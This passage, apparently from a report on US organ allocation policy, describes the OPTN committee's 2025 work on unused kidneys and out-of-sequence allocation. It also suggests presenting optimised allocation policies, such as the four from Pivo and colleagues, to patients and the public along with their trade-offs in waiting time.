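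By early 2025 the committee was also working on unused kidneys and allocation out of sequence, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). Neither was among the attributes in its 2022 survey. If the project resumes, the committee could show patients, donors and the public a few optimised policies like the four from Pivo and colleagues. It could tell them which groups would wait longer under each policy and ask which policies they could accept.
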